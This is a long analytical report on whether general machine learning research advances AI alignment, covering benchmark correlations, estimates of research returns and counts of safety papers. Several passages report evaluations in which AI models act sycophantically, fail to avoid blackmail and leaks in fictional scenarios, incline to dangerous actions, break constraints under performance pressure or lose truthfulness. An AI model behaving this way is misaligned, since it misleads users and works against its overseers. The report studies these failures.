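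The history of particular methods is more informative, though it makes credit harder to divide. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the original model trains to score well on those predictions. AI companies use RLHF, or close variants, on most of their chatbots. Reinforcement learning came from universities, and so did the idea of training an agent with a person's feedback, as in TAMER. In 2017 a group at OpenAI and DeepMind that included safety researchers made learning from human comparisons work with deep neural networks. The language models also came from a company. Transformer observes that OpenAI made the breakthrough behind GPT in 2018, though a university lab could in theory have done so, since training a language model then took only a handful of graphics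 processors.

RLHF needed all of these contributions. If removing any one of them would have prevented or long delayed the method, each could be given most of the credit, and the shares would add up to far more than 100 percent. Leech's model avoids this problem by counting people, but a funder can't, because a grant has counterfactual value only if it pays for a contribution that would otherwise be missing.

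Adversarial training is a clear case of spillover from general research. The 2015 work on Leech's list came from Google researchers who were studying why small changes to an image could fool a classifier. Alignment researchers later took up the idea, and developers now train language models on attempts to trick them. However, the original work came from industry, which Leech's headcount leaves out.

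By contrast, general research seems to have contributed little to mechanistic interpretability. Academics had published many methods for explaining what models do, but a commenter on Leech's post estimated that over 90 percent of this work had very little value for understanding how models work internally. The commenter knew of only one real effort at the level of individual neurons and connections, the Circuits research by Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI. Circuits studied image-recognition networks that general research had produced, but its method came from the dedicated field. This was one person's assessment, and academics have done more of this work since. Still, counting papers on explaining models would have badly overestimated academia's contribution to this part of alignment.

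General research is sometimes useful for alignment only after dedicated alignment research has been done. Formal methods, a long-established branch of computer science, can prove that a program meets a precise specification. Another commenter objected that nobody has a specification for "is aligned" or "doesn't manipulate us", and that the proofs will not help until alignment researchers produce one.

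### How large should the discount be?

Most replies to Leech's post accepted that some academic work is relevant and argued about how much to discount it for aiming at something else. Shlegeris gave about a 30 percent chance that Leech was roughly right. He thought it more likely that the discount should be larger, because alignment probably requires focused attention and people trying to do something else will probably not help much with some of the core problems. He suggested estimating the discount from total contributions. He thought dedicated researchers did about 70 percent of all the work, weighted by value, which he said implied a discount much larger than 80 percent.

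In the invented example, if 110 dedicated researchers do 70 percent of the work, everyone else does as much as 47 dedicated researchers would. Dividing that among 1,620 relevant academics gives each about 3 percent of the value of a dedicated researcher, a discount of 97 percent. The average academic's relevance share then falls from 0.36 percent to about 0.05 percent, so it would take around 1,900 average academics to match one dedicated researcher.

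Another commenter, Vojta, asked how much less useful work becomes when the people doing it don't know that AI could pose an existential risk. He thought the loss might be only 10 percent but would not have been too surprised by 98 percent. If this were the only discount, the academics in the example would be equivalent to between 32 and 1,458 dedicated researchers.

Vojta concluded that a large loss, at the pessimistic end of his range, would mean huge gains from getting academics to work on the problem for the right reasons. If the loss is 98 percent, an academic who starts aiming at alignment becomes 50 times as useful. If it is 10 percent, the same change makes them only 11 percent more useful. A large loss is therefore a reason to make grants that change what academics work on, rather than to fund general research as it stands.

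Leech welcomed the idea of weighting work by value and asked whether anyone knew of a review of contributions to alignment that would make it possible. He thought the disagreement probably came in part from his assumption that general AI research skills transfer fairly well to alignment. He also conceded that a percentage discount might be the wrong approach altogether. If short-term and long-term safety were separate classes of problem, and work on one barely helped with the other, the relevance of academic work would be near zero.

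Leech thought the underlying question of how often scientists solve a problem without meaning to deserved its own essay. Unrelated work often helps a little, but how often it provides the crucial step is much less clear. He speculated that targeted research might be to average academic research what a charity chosen for its impact is to the average charity, in which case aiming at the problem would matter a great deal.

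Others questioned whether the total mattered. One reply echoed Ben Todd's point that every cause receives indirect help, saying it would be weird to call animal welfare well resourced because a huge academic field studies animals. Leech answered that the absolute level is important even if it leaves the ranking of causes unchanged. He said people planning safety work need to know whether "a giant wave of thousands of smart people" is coming, because that would change what they should do.

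The contribution also depends on which parts of alignment the research addresses. One commenter distinguished between parts that can replace each other and parts that can't. Debate and amplification are both proposals for supervising very capable systems, so neglecting one is fine if the other works. But a system probably needs to be both robust and aligned, and progress on robustness can't make up for a failure to give it the right goals. If academia does a lot of work on one necessary part and almost none on another, counting its researchers overstates how close the whole problem is to being solved.

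### Some research areas help more than others

In 2020, Andrew Critch, who co-wrote a survey of research directions for AI and existential risk, scored ten existing areas of AI research. He rated how much a contribution to each area would help with what he calls existential safety, meaning preventing AI risks on the scale of human extinction. He also rated how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. He describes the scores as entirely subjective.

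| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |
| Accountability | 8/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |
| Computational social choice | 7/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 | 3/10 |
| Fairness | 6/10 | 7/10 | 3/10 | 2/10 |
| Side-effect minimization | 4/10 | 6/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
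| Agent foundations | 3/10 | 9/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1/10 | 5/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Preference learning | 1/10 | 5/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |

The second column doesn't directly measure relevance to alignment, because Critch treats alignment and existential safety as different goals. He uses "alignment" to mean getting one AI system to do what one person or institution wants. He worries more about what happens when many institutions deploy many such systems at once, which is why he rates computational social choice, the study of algorithms for making group decisions, so highly. He gives preference learning the lowest score even though he says it is "of course helpful to AI alignment", partly because he thinks progress on it would speed up the deployment of powerful systems. It would rank much higher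 for a funder who only wanted to solve alignment.

His reasons are more useful than his scores. He argues that robustness to unfamiliar conditions will never be neglected, because technology companies can't sell AI products that fail outside the laboratory. Preference learning has always been crucial to advertising. General research in areas like these may well contribute to alignment, but an extra grant would add little because others have a strong commercial reason to fund the work anyway.

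Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they make decisions, is at the other extreme. Critch estimated that about half of the world's progress on it happened at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit, and he expected academia to add little by default. He gave interpretability his highest helpfulness score, tied with accountability. It was still fairly neglected in 2020, but he expected most of that neglect to be gone by 2030 because companies would need interpretability to develop their own products. If he is right, a funder would do better to discount each area separately than to apply one average discount to all general research.

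### Which safety properties improve as models get better?

Another way to estimate the contribution of general research is to check whether more capable models also do better on safety tests, as they should if general progress improves safety. This avoids having to decide how much credit each researcher deserves.

Ren, Basart and colleagues made the first large comparison of this kind in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected the scores of a few dozen language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used principal component analysis to find the dimension along which the models differed most. For models trained to chat, this dimension explained about 71 percent of the variation, and each model's position on it became its capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100 percent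 means the rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. They treated anything below 40 percent as low.

| Property, with higher scores meaning safer | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Recognizing everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
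| Resisting older kinds of misleading text | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting automated jailbreaks | TAP | −42.8% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety tests mostly tracked capability. More capable models knew more about ethics, but they did not behave more ethically in the games, and they were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. General improvements therefore seem to give models more of the knowledge that safety requires without reliably making them act on it. Ren and colleagues noticed this pattern but warned against relying on it without measuring each case.

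How strongly a property correlates with accuracy can depend as much on the measure as on the property. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among the chat models, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5 percent when measured by the Brier score, a common measure, but 20.1 percent when measured by root mean squared calibration error. The Brier score combines calibration with accuracy, so a model can improve it just by getting more answers right.

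These correlations are limited evidence about the effects of research. More capable models also used more computing power in training, and the correlations with computing power were mostly similar (79.8 percent for MT-Bench, for example). Some of the improvement may therefore come from bigger training budgets, which a grant to a university department doesn't provide. A test can also be a poor measure of progress in a field. Ren and colleagues judged research on scalable oversight, the supervision of systems that know more than their supervisors, partly by GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and found a correlation of 77.7 percent. But a model's ability to answer these questions doesn't show whether a person could catch its mistakes.

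Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should work on problems that persist as models grow, because if a safety property improves with capability, future models will probably have more of it anyway. They also suggest that these problems change over time. ANLI and a similar test for image models may once have measured something distinct, but by 2024 scores on them mostly reflected general performance. General research can therefore contribute a great deal to a safety property and still give funders little reason to pay for more such research.

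The models in that comparison are now old, and more recent evidence gives less support to the idea that general progress improves alignment. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined AI agents are to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and also among the most inclined to cause harm, while Claude 4 Sonnet also had a high rating but was much less inclined to cause harm.

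*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on two tests of knowledge with how often they avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Across 21 models the correlation was −0.44, so models that scored higher on knowledge tended to avoid these behaviors less often. The same researchers found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but it vanished when they tested 18. A quarter of randomly chosen groups of seven models produced a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Comparisons of a few models, including many of those below, are therefore weak evidence.

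However, *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents that operate computers stay safe over long tasks, found that models better at following instructions were generally safer, especially among proprietary models. It counted only runs that ended in a clear safe or unsafe result. It also attributed part of the pattern to safety tuning, so the improvement may not all come from capability.

Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the differences between companies. Accuracy on GPQA's hardest questions rose from 62.1 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 91.9 percent for Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, but *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the two models had almost identical average scores for sycophancy, 1.43 and 1.42. The paper suggests that RLHF-style training is responsible, because it teaches models to agree with users. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human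 rights to people's actual circumstances, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 for capability, but its average score for avoiding harm was 0.09 points lower.

In other model families, scaling up made some models safer and others less safe. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested models under pressure to meet performance targets. Between the versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), 12.5 percent of cases went from safe to unsafe. In Alibaba's Qwen3.6 family, 16.2 percent of cases went from unsafe to safe with the larger model, and only 1.2 percent got worse. The proposed explanation is that capability makes a model better at whatever its plan already emphasizes, whether hitting the target or respecting the rules.

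*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) offers a formula for a similar reversal. It compares models of increasing size within a family and measures how much truthfulness changes for each unit of improvement in reasoning:

change in truthfulness per unit of reasoning = γ₀ × log₁₀(N ÷ N_c)

N is the model's size and N_c is a critical size. Below N_c, the logarithm is negative, so better reasoning comes with less truthfulness. Above N_c, the two improve together. N_c and γ₀, which sets how quickly the relationship strengthens, depend on how developers train the model. This could help explain why an early study found the largest models least truthful while Ren and colleagues found the opposite, though the two studies also tested different kinds of models.

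A model may not have a single level of safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and needed three separate abilities to explain the results well. Strictness in refusing requests was almost unrelated to the ability behind TruthfulQA, with a correlation of 0.01. General research could therefore improve one of these abilities without improving another. For example, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that in one family of image-reading models, sycophancy about images rose from 72.4 to 95.3 percent between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions, while reliance on the wording of a question instead of the image fell from 27.5 to 4.7 percent.

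Some failures may also persist, without getting worse, as models become more capable. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) divided models' errors into consistent mistakes and random ones. Longer reasoning made the failures more random, but the effect of model size depended on the experiment. The paper concluded that scale alone seems unlikely to remove the randomness.

Research aimed at a specific safety problem appears to contribute more to alignment than general research does. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of work on how AI agents fail, concludes that fine-tuning for safety reduced vulnerability substantially more than growth in general capability would predict. In another example, sycophancy increased with size in Google's PaLM models, up to 540 billion parameters, but the same researchers found an inexpensive remedy in training the models on a set of artificial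 examples. This training used ordinary machine learning techniques, but increasing the models' size had not solved the problem on its own.

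## Is general machine learning research becoming less productive?

The value of general research for alignment depends partly on how much each extra researcher adds to machine learning. By economists' standard measure, machine learning research seems to be getting less productive, but the size of the decline depends on what counts as output, and growth in computing power distorts nearly all the data.

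### The Moore's law result

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the effort behind it:

research productivity = growth rate of output ÷ effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers. Dividing by wages removes growth in spending that only reflects higher pay.

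Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That pace held for decades, but by 2014 sustaining it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. They also found declines in agriculture and drug development.

Research productivity can fall without progress slowing. Chips improved as quickly in 2014 as in 1971, but the same improvement took far more research.

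### Jones's equation

Most estimates for software rely on an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe how research produces new ideas. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods from the research group Epoch AI, write it as:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

- A is the level of the technology. For software it is usually efficiency, so A doubles when a program needs half as much computation to perform equally well.
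- I is the research input, such as the number of researchers.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- β (beta) is how quickly progress gets harder as the technology improves. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve. If β is 0, progress gets no harder.
- λ (lambda) is how much it helps to have more researchers at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they duplicate some of each other's work or get in each other's way.

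The returns to research effort, r, are λ ÷ β. In the long run, r is the number of doublings of efficiency that come from each doubling of research input. If efficiency grows at a constant rate, the right-hand side of the equation has to stay constant too, which means that the growth in I must exactly offset the growth in A. This gives a simple way to estimate r:

r = λ ÷ β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of I

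Under Moore's law, a doubling every two years is growth of about 35 percent a year, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold over 43 years, or about 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 5. This calculation is rough, but it shows that a field can have a high r even though its research productivity has fallen sharply. Research productivity falls whenever effort has to grow to keep progress steady, and r measures how much effort has to grow. For the American economy as a whole, r was only about 0.27 between 1948 and 2014, because productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year while research input grew by 5.15 percent.

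Research productivity is an average, but a funder needs to know the marginal return. In Jones's equation, one more researcher raises the growth rate by λ times research productivity. If λ is 0.4, the next researcher adds 40 percent as much to growth as the average researcher.

λ is hard to measure separately from β. When inputs and outputs both grow exponentially, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β. In the American data, the two series had a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this makes nearly seventy years of observations about as useful as three for telling λ and β apart.

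### Estimates for machine learning

In his 2020 dissertation, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, Tamay Besiroglu applied this approach to machine learning. He measured output by performance on 93 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and input by the number of authors, and found that research productivity was falling.

Besiroglu later worked on the 2024 survey, which estimated r for several kinds of software. Only two of these, computer vision and reinforcement learning, are branches of machine learning. The others include SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming, which finds the best way to divide up limited resources.

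| Field | Output | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Training efficiency, 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Amount of experience needed, 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | Running time, 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | Running time, 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer chess (Stockfish) | Computation needed for the same strength of play | 0.83 | Standard error of 0.15 |

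The ranges in the first four rows are 90 percent intervals. They are wide because each estimate comes from a single data point, the average rate at which efficiency improved over the whole period. The input was the number of people who had published on the subject. Erdil and colleagues started with a very vague assumption about r, with a 90 percent interval from about 0.03 to 37, and updated it with that data point using Bayesian inference. This narrowed the range a great deal, but one data point can't show whether Jones's equation describes the field.

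The chess estimate uses much better data. Stockfish is an open-source chess engine whose developers measure the effect of each improvement, which gave 255 observations of its efficiency. The input was the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes each day. The best fit had a λ of about 0.39, so doubling the number of tests would speed up progress by only about 31 percent.

Stockfish also shows that the simple method can be far off. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, so dividing the growth rates gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full analysis. The simple method is reliable when both series grow at steady rates, or when λ is large and the input keeps rising, but neither was true here. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the survey, puts more weight on chess than on the other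 fields because the chess data are the best. But a chess engine is a narrow program with a clear measure of success, so its returns may be weak evidence about returns in machine learning in general.

In computer vision, efficiency doubled every nine months, and dividing its growth rate by that of the number of authors gives an r of 1.45. These figures imply that the number of authors grew by almost 90 percent a year. If efficiency improved at a constant rate, research productivity fell by nearly half every year. A fall of that size took about a decade for chips.

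Much of this is probably an artifact of how the survey counted authors. It included only people who wrote about both computer vision and deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks), and few people did that in 2012. Many of the later authors could have already been working on vision with older methods. According to the survey itself, narrow measures of input can grow much faster than broad ones in a new field because they start from a lower base.

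A later analysis by Ho and Whitfill gives similar estimates. It found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Two of the three 90 percent intervals included values below 1, and the widest ran from 0.38 to 2.71.

### An estimate from inside the companies

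These estimates mostly count authors, but modern AI research also takes an enormous amount of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures research effort by combining the growth of three inputs: human researchers, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI systems that help with the research. It weights each input's growth by its share of spending, because a company that spends efficiently will put more money into the inputs that matter more.

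They then divide the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of this combined effort. A more efficient algorithm needs less computing power to train a model to a given level of ability. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, which makes r equal to 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort doubles efficiency. By Bloom's measure, research productivity would be falling by two thirds a year, because sustaining the same growth would take three times as much effort each year.

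The result depends heavily on which estimate of efficiency growth one uses. Cunningham and colleagues list several, and the next table shows, only as an illustration, what each would imply for r. One column assumes that effort doubles each year because some estimates of research staff growth are that low.

| Annual growth in algorithmic efficiency | r if effort triples each year | r if effort doubles each year |
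|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models, pretraining only) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2.5 times (largest models, pretraining only) | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 times (pretraining only) | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 times (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Researchers' estimates of r differ by a factor of more than five, even when they assume the equation is right. The available data can't settle whether r is above or below 1, which is what forecasters care most about because it would determine whether progress speeds up or fades once AI systems do all the research themselves.

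In every row of the table, efficiency grows at a constant rate while effort multiplies, so research productivity falls. If effort triples each year, the same researchers supported by a funder contribute a third as much to the growth rate as they did a year earlier, whether r is 0.4 or 2.1.

### Benchmark points or doublings of efficiency?

So far, progress has meant a percentage improvement in efficiency, but researchers can also measure it in other ways. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 researchers work on image recognition for six years. Every two years they make their methods four times as efficient, and each fourfold gain halves the number of mistakes on the benchmark.

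| Years | Benchmark score | Points gained | Efficiency (start = 1) | Doublings gained | Units of efficiency gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 60% → 80% | 20 | 1 → 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3–4 | 80% → 90% | 10 | 4 → 16 | 2 | 12 |
| 5–6 | 90% → 95% | 5 | 16 → 64 | 2 | 48 |

The number of researchers is the same throughout, but returns can accurately be described as falling, constant or rising, depending on how output is measured. They halve every two years when measured in benchmark points, stay constant when measured in doublings, and quadruple when measured in units of efficiency.

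Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing the scale on which exponential growth in effort eventually produces exponential growth in output, since that is the pattern Jones's equation describes. Chess strength is a good example. Players and programs have Elo ratings, which predict how often one will beat another. The survey converts a gain in rating into a gain in efficiency with this formula:

efficiency multiplier = e^(rating points gained ÷ 143)

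By this formula, about 99 points are worth one doubling. An engine that gains 99 points every year therefore doubles its efficiency every year, even though its rating rises linearly. If the survey had used the ratings themselves in Jones's equation, a rise from 3,000 to 3,099 would have counted as growth of about 3 percent instead of 100 percent, and the estimate of r would have been far lower.

The choice of scale also explains how an r above 1 can be consistent with diminishing returns. If λ is 1 and efficiency started out very low, Jones's equation has a simple solution:

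efficiency ∝ (total past effort)^r

Suppose r is 1.5 and total effort grows tenfold. Efficiency then rises about 32-fold, or five doublings. The next researcher adds about three times as many units of efficiency as before, but only a tenth as many doublings, because each doubling of total effort produces 1.5 doublings of efficiency. Measured in doublings, returns follow the logarithmic pattern from Cotton-Barratt's models for any value of r.

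A funder would want to measure progress by its value for alignment, which may call for a different scale from the one that fits the equation. If the harm from a system is proportional to how often it fails, cutting the failure rate from 40 to 20 percent is worth twice as much as cutting it from 20 to 10. Benchmark points would then be a good measure, and returns in the example would be falling quickly. If a system is useful only once it fails less than once in a million attempts, it makes more sense to count halvings of the failure rate, since each one is another step toward that goal.

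### Computing power grew at the same time

The most serious problem with all these estimates is that research effort and computing power grew together. The computing power used to train notable AI models has increased four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Researchers usually estimate how much of a model's improvement came from more computing power and credit the rest to better methods. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the improvement credited to methods may have come from the extra computing power, or been possible only because of it. That would make estimates of r too high.

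Some methods are much more useful at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains when there is plenty of computing power for training but relatively small ones when there is little. A researcher who compared only small models would find it less impressive than someone at a large company would.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show how this can mislead. The usual method assumes that a model's capability, C, is the quality of the algorithms, A, multiplied by the computing power used in training, T. They consider what would happen if good algorithms helped only when there was enough computing power to use them:

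C = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Suppose that A is 100 and stays there, while T rises from 10 to 100. Capability rises from 10 × 10 = 100 to 100 × 100 = 10,000. Someone using the usual method would divide capability by computing power and get 10 at the start and 100 at the end. They would conclude that research had made the algorithms ten times better, although the algorithms had not changed at all. (The numbers are invented.)

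Real progress is unlikely to be this extreme. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that researchers may have developed methods for large models because they expected more computing power. If they had expected a shortage, they might have found better ways to train small models, as academic groups already do to some extent. So the historical data can't show how much progress researchers would have made without the extra computing power.

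The two are also difficult to separate using statistics. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute researchers for computing power, based on how the companies responded to changes in relative prices, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest experiments in which a company gives some teams more researchers and others more computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

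Other errors could make r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better ways for models to use tools. Chan and colleagues list possible errors in both directions but don't settle on a corrected figure. A university grant that hires three researchers without giving them more computing power may still achieve less than the historical value of r suggests.

### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

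Some other evidence suggests that machine learning research is becoming more difficult. As a field accumulates knowledge, newcomers have to learn more before they can contribute, which economists call the burden of knowledge. If this burden is growing, we would expect researchers to specialize more, work in larger teams and cite more earlier work. Brendel and Schweitzer found that the teams writing leading mathematics and economics articles have grown.

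AI papers fit this pattern too. In a dozen long-running AI journals and conferences, the average number of authors and references per paper rose between 1983 and 2023. Both rose more steeply in prominent preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from about 2012 onward.

This is weak evidence, however. Graduate students now face pressure to publish more papers, which they can do by collaborating on more of them. Citation habits have also changed. A better test would check whether people are getting older when they first publish, as Brendel and Schweitzer did for mathematics and economics. Teams could also grow without each person achieving less, since a larger team might produce a more important paper.

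Some critics doubt that ideas are getting harder to find. Guzey and colleagues argued in 2021 that other reasonable measures of research input would change the conclusion Bloom's team reached. They criticized the team's analysis of Moore's law as well as of the wider economy.

Erdil and colleagues found some support for the criticism when they reanalyzed data for the American economy. They tested whether the number of researchers affected productivity growth, and couldn't rule out that it had no effect (p = 0.13). If it had none, a rise in researcher numbers alongside modest growth wouldn't be evidence of how hard ideas are to find, because the extra people might have been working on something else. They concluded that anyone who believes more researchers drove growth has to do so for other reasons.

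Stockfish passed the same test (p = 0.004), so testing does seem to have influenced its progress. But cause and effect may run in both directions, because developers might run more tests when they have promising ideas. The data for computer vision and reinforcement learning are too sparse to test this.

A field can also get new ideas from outside. In 2020, Stockfish's efficiency jumped when its developers added a small neural network for judging positions. The number of chess tests doesn't include the decades of neural network research that made this possible. Similarly, a count of machine learning authors leaves out the people who designed faster chips, wrote better software libraries or did the mathematics that later methods relied on. If this outside work grew more slowly than the number of machine learning authors, the usual measure would exaggerate the decline in productivity.

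The doubts about the American economy don't easily apply to machine learning, because the machine learning workforce grew so much faster. For research productivity to stay constant while the number of researchers grows tenfold, the growth rate of efficiency must also rise tenfold. None of the efficiency estimates suggests that kind of acceleration. Proportional progress per researcher therefore seems very likely to have declined, though how fast is uncertain.

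### When AI systems do some of the research

Until recently, counting people was a reasonable way to measure research labor, but it is quickly becoming less so at AI companies. Chan and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that AI systems completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March.

If economists keep measuring research effort only by the number of researchers, they will make human research look more productive than it is, because they will leave out the help researchers get from AI. In a hypothetical year when efficiency triples and the number of researchers doubles, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of researchers gives an r of about 1.6. But if AI assistance caused total research effort to triple too, r would be only 1.

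Cunningham and colleagues include this help in their measure of effort, but they found no data on how much companies spend on it. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this growth out of their main calculation because the share probably started low.

Even a small share of spending could matter at that rate of growth. If 5 percent of spending went to an input that grew 100-fold in a year while everything else tripled, total effort would grow about 3.6-fold, and r would fall from 1 to about 0.86. This calculation only shows how sensitive the estimate is, because the extra input might also have made efficiency grow faster.

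It is also hard to convert AI assistance into an equivalent number of researchers. In a survey by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. Across this range, 1,000 researchers with AI assistance could do as much as 1,400 to 4,000 without it, so counting them as 1,000 could greatly understate research effort.

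AI systems also seem to run into diminishing returns when they do this research. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labor for each 1 percent improvement, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results came from a single run on one task, so they are only early evidence that a large increase in AI labor might use up the easy improvements in an area without making much progress on the difficult ones.

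### What these figures leave out for alignment

A funder can't use r directly to decide how much general research is worth for alignment. The output in these estimates is capability, or the efficiency with which developers produce it. The return for alignment depends on a second factor:

alignment progress per dollar = capability progress per dollar × alignment progress per unit of capability progress

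All the estimates of r concern the first factor. The second could be rising or falling. It could also be close to zero, as the comparison of Gemini models suggests for sycophancy, or negative if faster progress leaves less time to make systems safe. The formula also leaves out research that helps alignment without improving capability, such as a better method for inspecting a network. If universities shifted toward such research, efficiency might improve more slowly while the benefit to alignment grew.

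The most recent figures also come mainly from a few companies, which use different inputs from a university department. Epoch AI estimates that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its models. An academic grant pays mostly for people, who may study theory or small models that have no effect on the efficiency of the largest ones. Cunningham and colleagues assume an r of 1, which describes what happens when companies increase their staff and computing power together, not what one more doctoral student would add.

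## What does extra money for alignment research buy now that the field has grown?

Despite its problems, r describes how progress in machine learning responds to effort. Nobody can calculate an equivalent for alignment, because researchers have no agreed measure of progress on it. Instead, a funder has to work out how much the field has grown, then look for indirect evidence of what more money would buy, such as the proposals that grantmakers turn down.

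### Growth in papers and people

A 2026 classification covers all 55,794 papers that the three main machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) have accepted since 2019. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four groups: the safety of advanced AI; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers in the first group.

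| Conference year | Papers on AI safety | Safety as a share of the total | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers slightly more than doubled each year, on average, between 2019 and 2025. The conferences accepted 20 to 30 percent of submissions throughout, so looser standards don't explain the growth. Relabeling might explain some of it. A researcher who studied misleading images in 2019 might call the same work AI safety today, and a classifier that reads only titles and abstracts would count it as a safety paper.

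Four subjects account for 73 percent of the papers: interpretability (657), training methods for alignment (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (286). Only 34 papers are about scheming and deception, 27 about agent foundations and 9 about control, which means getting useful work out of AI systems safely even if they are misaligned.

The people who built the classification also searched the full texts for links to a list of safety organizations and funders. They found such links in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 they could retrieve from 2026. These are minimum figures, because the search missed any group that wasn't on the list. The dedicated organizations publish far more than they used to, but most of the growth has come from researchers elsewhere. This lowers the counterfactual value of some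 grants. Universities now publish a lot of interpretability research without help from specialist funders, so a grant for one more such paper may pay for something that would have appeared anyway.

Counts that use a wider definition are much larger. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which analyzes data on scientific publications, trained a model to search hundreds of millions of articles for anything commonly linked to AI safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles between 2018 and 2023, or 2 percent of all AI research. The conference classification found 215 between 2019 and 2023.

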